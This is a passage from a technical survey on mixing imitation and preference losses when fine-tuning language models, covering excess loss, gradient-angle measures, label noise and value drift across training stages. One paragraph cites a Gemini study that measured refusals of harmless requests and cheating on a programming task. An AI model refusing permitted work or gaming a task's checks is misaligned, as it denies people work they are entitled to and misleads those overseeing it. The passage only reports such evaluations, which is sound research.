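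Much of the 2025 and 2026 work on changing weights concerns reasoning tasks, where the feedback is a check of the final answer rather than a comparison between responses. *Beyond Two-Stage Training* (2025) gives the common form as a reinforcement learning objective plus $\mu$ times an imitation objective on expert solutions. The methods from *SRFT* (2025) and *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts* (2025) (CHORD), both mentioned earlier, adjust this balance during training. Other methods in the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) learn the weight, confine imitation to adapters, or choose between imitation and reinforcement learning for each problem according to its difficulty or whether the model solved it. These losses have the same scheduling problem as losses that use preferences, but their results don't carry over directly. A correct expert solution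 earns the full reward, so imitation and reward maximization favor the same final answer, whereas labelers can prefer another response to a good demonstration.

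## Whether a single loss makes conflict easier to see

If demonstrations and comparisons favor different behavior, a developer may want to fix the data before choosing a mixing weight. A single-stage loss seems well suited to finding such conflicts because the imitation and preference terms appear in one formula and apply to the same model, but whether it helps depends on what the developer measures besides the total loss.

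### What a single loss puts on record

A single-stage loss requires an explicit weight to balance demonstrations against comparisons, whereas in sequential training that balance can go unstated. Other people can see the weight and object to it, although its meaning depends on the scale of each term.

Joint training also computes both losses for the same parameters at every step. A developer could log the imitation loss during a separate DPO stage by running a forward pass on some demonstrations, but DPO doesn't require this.

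A sweep over the weight gives more information than a single run. Take the earlier example in which demonstrations show the terse summary (A) 80% of the time and labelers favor it 30% of the time. With β = 1, the sweep gives these excess losses (how far each term stands above its minimum when trained alone), in nats, the unit of a natural logarithm:

| Preference share $w$ | Probability of A | Excess imitation loss | Excess preference loss |
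|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 0.25 | 0.675 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 0.75 | 0.425 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0 |

Raising the preference share from 0 to 0.25 halves the excess preference loss and increases the excess demonstration loss by 0.04. Raising it from 0.75 to 1 reduces the excess preference loss by only 0.03 and increases the excess demonstration loss by 0.24. If both datasets favored A 55% of the time, every preference share would give the same policy, and both excess losses would be zero in every row.

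Published weight sweeps rarely include a table showing how much each loss worsened. In the HyPO study, for example, Yuan and colleagues used a benchmark score to choose among five weights, which doesn't show this.

### What separate stages leave behind

Training in sequence produces intermediate models that a developer can inspect. In the example, the SFT checkpoint gives A a probability of 80%, while a reward model trained on the comparisons predicts that labelers will favor A 30% of the time. A developer who compares the two models can see the conflict before training a policy that combines them. DPO has no separate reward model, so running it after SFT leaves only the SFT checkpoint to inspect.

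You can't see the conflict in the final policy, whether training is sequential or joint. Li and colleagues show that, for a fixed set of responses, the usual sequential training adds the reward implied by the demonstrations to the reward learned from comparisons, while their joint method takes a weighted average of the two separately fitted policies. With β = 1 and equal weights, sequential training gives A a probability of 63% and the joint method gives it 55%. Both policies look as if they came from data that mildly favored A.

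A study of Gemini illustrates the value of an intermediate model. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), the interpretability team at Google DeepMind fine-tuned pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini's supervised data, then compared them with the production versions, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The two groups scored similarly on alignment dilemmas, refusals of harmless requests, unsafe answers and cheating on a programming task. The team concluded that pretraining and SFT together account for most of Gemini's safety-relevant behavior, and did not extend the claim to other model families. If Gemini had learned from all its feedback in one stage, the team would have had to train a model without the later feedback just for this comparison.

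A developer who uses a single-stage loss can check for conflict by training one model on each term alone. These two runs also supply the minimum values for calculating excess loss. Training in two stages has a practical advantage because it already includes the imitation-only run.

Neither schedule can reveal a conflict with demonstrations that are not used in training. ORPO, RPO and many other losses imitate the chosen responses, which are A in only 30% of the example's comparisons. At β = 1, both terms then reach their minimum when A has a probability of 0.30, and both excess losses are zero. The demonstrations, in which people wrote A 80% of the time, affect neither the result nor the training logs.

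### Two datasets with the same total loss

The example can also show how little we can learn from the total loss. Suppose one developer has the conflicting data, and another has demonstrations and comparisons that both favor A 55% of the time. Both developers add the two losses with equal weight and β = 1.

| | Data favor A 80% and 30% | Data favor A 55% and 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Final probability of A | 0.55 | 0.55 |
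| Total loss | 1.376 | 1.376 |
| Imitation loss | 0.638 | 0.688 |
| Lowest imitation loss when trained alone | 0.500 | 0.688 |
| Excess imitation loss | 0.138 | 0 |
| Preference loss | 0.738 | 0.688 |
| Lowest preference loss when trained alone | 0.611 | 0.688 |
| Excess preference loss | 0.127 | 0 |

The totals match at every point in training, not only at the end. If $p$ is the probability of A, the total for the conflicting data is

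$$-(0.8 + 0.3)\log p - (0.2 + 0.7)\log(1-p),$$

and the shares of 55% add up to the same coefficients, 1.1 and 0.9. The two developers would see identical loss curves and identical total gradients.

The separate terms differ, but their raw values are easy to misread. The imitation loss is lower for the conflicting data because an 80–20 split is easier to predict than a 55–45 split. The developer can see the conflict clearly only after subtracting from each term the lowest loss it reaches when minimized alone.

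Fernando and colleagues measure something else, the optimality gap, which is the distance between a model's weighted loss and the lowest weighted loss that any parameters achieve. That gap is zero for both datasets here. With $\lambda$ as the weight on the preference term, $\mathcal{L}_\lambda$ as the weighted loss, and $E$ for excess loss, the two measures are related by

$$\lambda E_{\text{pref}} + (1-\lambda) E_{\text{imit}} = \big[\mathcal{L}_\lambda(\theta) - \min \mathcal{L}_\lambda\big] + \big[\min \mathcal{L}_\lambda - \lambda \min \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} - (1-\lambda)\min \mathcal{L}_{\text{imit}}\big].$$

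The first bracket is the optimality gap, which better or longer training can reduce. The second is the extra loss from using one model for both terms, which remains however long training continues. In the conflicting example, this extra loss is 0.13 nats.

For monitoring, a developer could estimate the imitation minimum by running a few supervised steps on a copy of the model, as in the bilevel method from *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025). This would take less compute than a separate run, but a few steps rarely reach the true minimum, so the estimate would be too high and the excess loss would look too small.

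### Limits of the excess-loss test

The result above depends on β = 1. At β = 0.1 and equal weights, the conflicting data give excess losses of about 0.002 for imitation and 0.11 for preference, which correctly shows that the model fit the demonstrations at the expense of the comparisons. But if the demonstrations and comparisons both favor A 80% of the time, the excess preference loss is 0.15, higher than with the conflicting data. This happens because, when β is small, different policies minimize the two losses even if the data agree.

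One remedy is to freeze the trained policy and fit a new, nonnegative value of β to held-out comparisons before computing the preference loss. When both datasets favor A, a value of about 0.9 makes the predicted preference 80%, and the excess disappears. When labelers favor B but the policy favors A, the best value is zero, which predicts an even split and leaves an excess of 0.08.

Averaging over tokens can also hide a conflict. Most training logs report the average loss per token. If a summary has 200 tokens, an excess of 0.14 nats for the whole response is only 0.0007 nats per token, which is easy to miss among ordinary fluctuations.

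Averages over prompts can also hide losses on some of those prompts. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on one objective and then on another, using pairs of objectives from four datasets. On the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, they trained for helpfulness first and harmlessness second. During the second stage, the average margin on the helpfulness comparisons rose from 0.62 to 1.23, but the share of those comparisons on which the model had improved over the base model fell from 67% to 57%. The average rose because large gains on some comparisons outweighed losses on others.

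The minimum should come from held-out data, because a large model can memorize its training examples and drive both losses toward zero. Even on held-out data, excess loss measures fit to the data rather than output quality, and the two diverged in the InstructGPT experiments.

### Why the angle between gradients can mislead

A more common way to look for conflict is to compare the directions of the two gradients. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them,

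$$\cos\varphi = \frac{g_{\text{imit}} \cdot g_{\text{pref}}}{\|g_{\text{imit}}\|\,\|g_{\text{pref}}\|},$$

where $g_{\text{imit}}$ and $g_{\text{pref}}$ are the gradients of the two losses. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 at a right angle and −1 when they are exactly opposed.

Wherever the weighted loss is stationary, its gradient is zero, so

$$\lambda g_{\text{pref}} = -(1-\lambda) g_{\text{imit}}.$$

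The two average gradients are exactly opposed at such a point unless both are zero. For the 80% and 30% data, the slopes with respect to the log-odds of A are −0.25 and +0.25. If the datasets favored A 56% and 54% of the time, the slopes would be −0.01 and +0.01. The cosine is −1 in both cases, but the gradients are 25 times as large in the first, so the angle means little without their size.

In practice, developers measure gradients on small batches, and sampling noise pulls the cosine between the two losses' gradients toward zero. Suppose each batch gradient includes independent noise ten times as long as the average gradient. Two average gradients that point in exactly opposite directions would then have a measured cosine of about −1/101, or −0.01, which a developer could easily mistake for no conflict.

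The sizes also determine whether a step does harm. Write $a$ for the length of the imitation gradient after weighting and $b$ for the length of the weighted preference gradient. A small step on the combined loss raises the imitation loss only if

$$\cos\varphi < -\frac{a}{b}.$$

If the two gradients are equally long, the combined step never raises either loss, whatever the angle between them. If the preference gradient is 12 times as long, a cosine of −0.09 is enough for the step to raise the imitation loss. *CGL* (2026), a method for training agents that operate graphical interfaces, checks only the sign of the cosine. It treats an imitation gradient and a reinforcement learning gradient as compatible when their cosine is zero or above, and otherwise removes the opposing part of the imitation gradient. By the inequality above, this rule can change the imitation gradient even when neither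 loss would have risen.

A positive or near-zero cosine can also come from features that all text shares. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) argues that the gradients of individual responses have a large common component. Supervised fine-tuning averages those gradients, so the common component remains and the gradients for unrelated tasks appear aligned. GRPO weights each response by an advantage, and the advantages for a prompt sum to zero, so the common component cancels.

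The same reasoning applies to DPO, which subtracts the gradient of the rejected response from that of the chosen one. Suppose each gradient is the sum of a shared component and an individual component, the shared component is ten times as long as each individual one, and all three components are orthogonal. The cosine between the gradient for imitating the chosen response and the DPO step is 0.07. Without the shared component, it would be 0.71. The data don't conflict in either case, because the imitated text is the chosen response.

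### What has been measured

Few studies have directly measured the angle between an imitation gradient and a preference gradient in language models. The analysis of displacement covers conflict within a single preference pair, where both loss terms use the same chosen response. The closest studies of separate objectives either use reinforcement learning on checkable answers in place of the preference loss or compare two preference losses.

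Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decouple before Integration*, combined an imitation loss with GRPO on mathematics problems and recorded a "gradient conflict ratio" that averaged 0.505 over 100 steps. They interpreted this as severe and persistent conflict but didn't define the ratio. If it is the share of parameters on which the two gradients have opposite signs, two unrelated gradients would also produce a ratio of about one half. They also compared two models trained from the same base, one by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning. The two models' updates had opposite signs on 44.9% of parameters, slightly less than the 50% expected by chance.

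Keeping only the largest 10% of each update reduced that figure to 7.1%, which the paper presents as removing interference. If the two selections were independent, they would share about 10% of the retained parameters and disagree on half of those, or 5%, so the drop mostly reflects how rarely the selections overlap. The paper shows more clearly that the imitation update was about 30 times as large as the reinforcement learning update, which would matter in any attempt to add the two.

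Bhandari and colleagues used DPO losses for both objectives. The clearest forgetting occurred on HH-RLHF, where training for harmlessness cut the earlier helpfulness margin by 69%, from 0.73 to 0.23. The average cosine between the two gradients was −0.007 in that run and ranged from −0.007 to +0.028 across all eight runs. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that direct opposition between the gradients is unlikely to be the main cause of forgetting, and suggest drift or unequal signal strength instead.

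That conclusion is reasonable but not secure. It rests on gradients measured at only five to eight points in each run, and only for the LoRA adapters, and noise can make opposed gradients look unrelated. Cross-evaluation gave much clearer evidence that each objective hurt the other, even though the gradients looked unrelated. After training for harmlessness alone, the model improved over the base model on only 38% of the helpfulness comparisons, where 50% would mean no change. After training for helpfulness alone, the figure for harmlessness was 41%.

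It is sensible to measure the cosine between gradients from batches of the same task as a baseline. Rao and Rachuri (2026) did this in *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* for Janus-Pro, a model that both answers questions about images and generates them. They applied a DPO loss to each ability. At 7 billion parameters, the average cosine between the two tasks was −0.0001, while batches from the same task averaged 0.040 for answering questions and 0.006 for generating images. Even gradients from the same task were therefore nearly orthogonal. The cosine between the tasks was negative in 47.5% of batches, so a rule that intervened on every negative value would have intervened almost half the time.

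The gradients differed much more in size. The one for image generation was about 14 times as long as the one for answering questions, largely because an image takes 576 tokens and an answer 30 to 100. Training on questions alone raised the model's score by 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 6, but training on both tasks with equal weights erased the gain. Rao and Rachuri blame the imbalance. But reweighting the losses to correct it raised the score by only 0.01 to 0.04, which was not statistically significant, so the imbalance is probably not the whole explanation.

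### Finding the cause

A positive excess loss shows that one model can't fit both terms as well as two separate models can, but it doesn't show that the demonstrations and comparisons disagree. Limited capacity, noisy labels and different prompt sets can produce the same result, and each requires a different check.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Data conflict | Collect demonstrations and comparisons on the same held-out prompts | Labelers regularly reject the demonstrated behavior |
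| Limited capacity | Train a larger model, or all parameters instead of adapters | Both excess losses shrink |
| Label noise | Ask the same people to judge some pairs again | Many answers change, and correcting for errors closes the gap |
| Different prompt sets | Compare results on the original prompts with results on shared ones | The two kinds of feedback agree on the shared prompts |

Limited capacity was the problem in the earlier one-parameter examples. Another way to test for it is to tag each training prompt to show whether it came with a demonstration or a comparison. A model with enough capacity can then learn a different behavior for each tag, so excess loss caused by data conflict should disappear, while excess loss caused by limited capacity should remain.

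Label noise can make datasets that agree appear to conflict. Suppose 80% of demonstrations show A and 80% of labelers prefer it, but 10% of their answers are mistakes. Labelers then choose A in only 74% of comparisons. If mistakes are independent, a labeler who judges the same pair twice will give the same answer 82% of the time. A developer can calculate the error rate from that figure, then use it to recover the original 80% from the observed 74%.

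Repeated judgments also separate mistakes from real differences between people, because people with a settled view will repeat their answers, while people who guess will often change them. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) points out that opposite labels for the same pair produce DPO terms that offset each other. The loss therefore treats a pair that divides two groups of people the same as one on which everybody guesses.

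The most common complication is probably that demonstrations and comparisons use different prompts, because developers tend to collect them separately. The two HH-RLHF datasets in the study by Bhandari and colleagues shared less than 1% of their prompts and had no pairs with reversed labels. Training on one still harmed performance on the other, presumably because the model generalized from the training data. This interference matters, but it isn't evidence that people disagree about how to answer any particular prompt.

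A shared set of held-out prompts can directly test whether the two losses conflict. For each prompt, one person writes a response, and the models trained on each loss alone generate others. Labelers then compare the responses without knowing where they came from. With 300 prompts, the standard error of a preference rate near 50% is about 3 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a moderate conflict. Ideally, some people both write and label, because otherwise a difference between the two groups could be mistaken for a difference between what people write and what they prefer.

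### When people prefer something other than the demonstration

The 2020 summarization study by Stiennon and colleagues included the most important part of this test, because labelers compared the models' summaries with the posters' own. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons won 61% of the time. A supervised model ten times larger, trained to imitate the posters, won only 43% of the time. Perfect imitation would have brought it to 50%, so more imitation could not have matched the smaller model's result.

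Raters in the SLiC-HF study also preferred a model's summaries to the ones the posters wrote. The CPO study found a similar pattern in translation, though it used scoring models as judges.

These results show a conflict between datasets, but they don't show that individuals choose differently from how they write, because the posters and the labelers were different people with different purposes. If the writers' purpose caused the conflict, a developer can address it by giving new writers the labelers' instructions. But if people recognize better summaries than they can write, new instructions will help less, and comparisons are the better source of training data. Few studies appear to have had the same people write and choose on the same prompts, and such studies are harder to do with newer datasets, because models write most of the demonstrations and often judge the comparisons too.

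### What each stage does to a model's values

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used intermediate checkpoints to trace how training changes a model's positions on contested questions. They used prompts from people in 75 countries to write 550 test questions on 11 topics, including immigration, abortion and the death penalty. At each checkpoint the model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92% of them.

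Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters were each trained on one of two instruction datasets. WildChat contains real conversations with ChatGPT, and Alpaca contains synthetic tasks with answers from an earlier OpenAI model. Both datasets taught the models political or moral positions, though neither was designed to. When the 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on WildChat, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, and most of the change came in the first 9% of training. On Alpaca, the probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.15 instead.

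The models' positions reflected the data. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and most of the neutral examples sampled were refusals. In Alpaca, 67% of the relevant examples were supportive.

Further training with PPO, DPO or SimPO on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF changed these positions less. Bhatia and colleagues describe the effect as minimal or absent, and attribute this to the preference data, where the chosen and rejected responses usually take similar positions and differ in style. However, in their results, SimPO training on UltraFeedback raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.18 on immigration and by 0.27 on climate action, both larger than the 0.15 shift on immigration that they count as an effect of SFT.

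They built a synthetic dataset of 9,453 prompts to test whether the data or the algorithms limited the change. Another model wrote a supportive and an opposing response to each prompt. In one version, the supportive response was the chosen one, and in the other the labels were reversed. The table shows how much the probability of the chosen position changed in the 3-billion-parameter Llama model after SFT on WildChat.

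| Topic | Chosen position | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Abortion | Support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Climate action | Support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| | Oppose | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |

Comparisons can therefore overturn the positions a model learned from demonstrations, if the chosen and rejected responses take different positions. Bhatia and colleagues argue that DPO moves a model only partway toward the chosen position when that position was unlikely after SFT. That fits the result on immigration, but on abortion and climate action DPO moved the model further toward opposition than toward support.

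The differences between algorithms are harder to interpret. Bhatia and colleagues explain them by the form of each objective, such as PPO's KL penalty. But DPO's learning rate was 20 times that of PPO and SimPO, which could account for much of the gap. PPO also sometimes had a large effect. After SFT on Alpaca, it raised the probability of opposing immigration by 0.37 when opposition was the chosen position. That figure needs checking, though, because the appendix lists identical changes for the Llama and Qwen models trained on Alpaca, probably through a copying error.

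The experiments always put SFT first, when a base model had the most to learn, so they don't show that demonstrations would dominate under a single-stage loss. The analysis of the datasets is useful under either schedule. If the chosen and rejected responses take the same position on immigration, the preference loss hardly depends on the model's own position. The model can then copy the demonstrations' position without any excess preference loss, even if labelers would have objected to it. A developer has to check that the chosen and rejected responses differ in the behavior in question before treating a low excess loss as evidence that the demonstrations and preferences agree.
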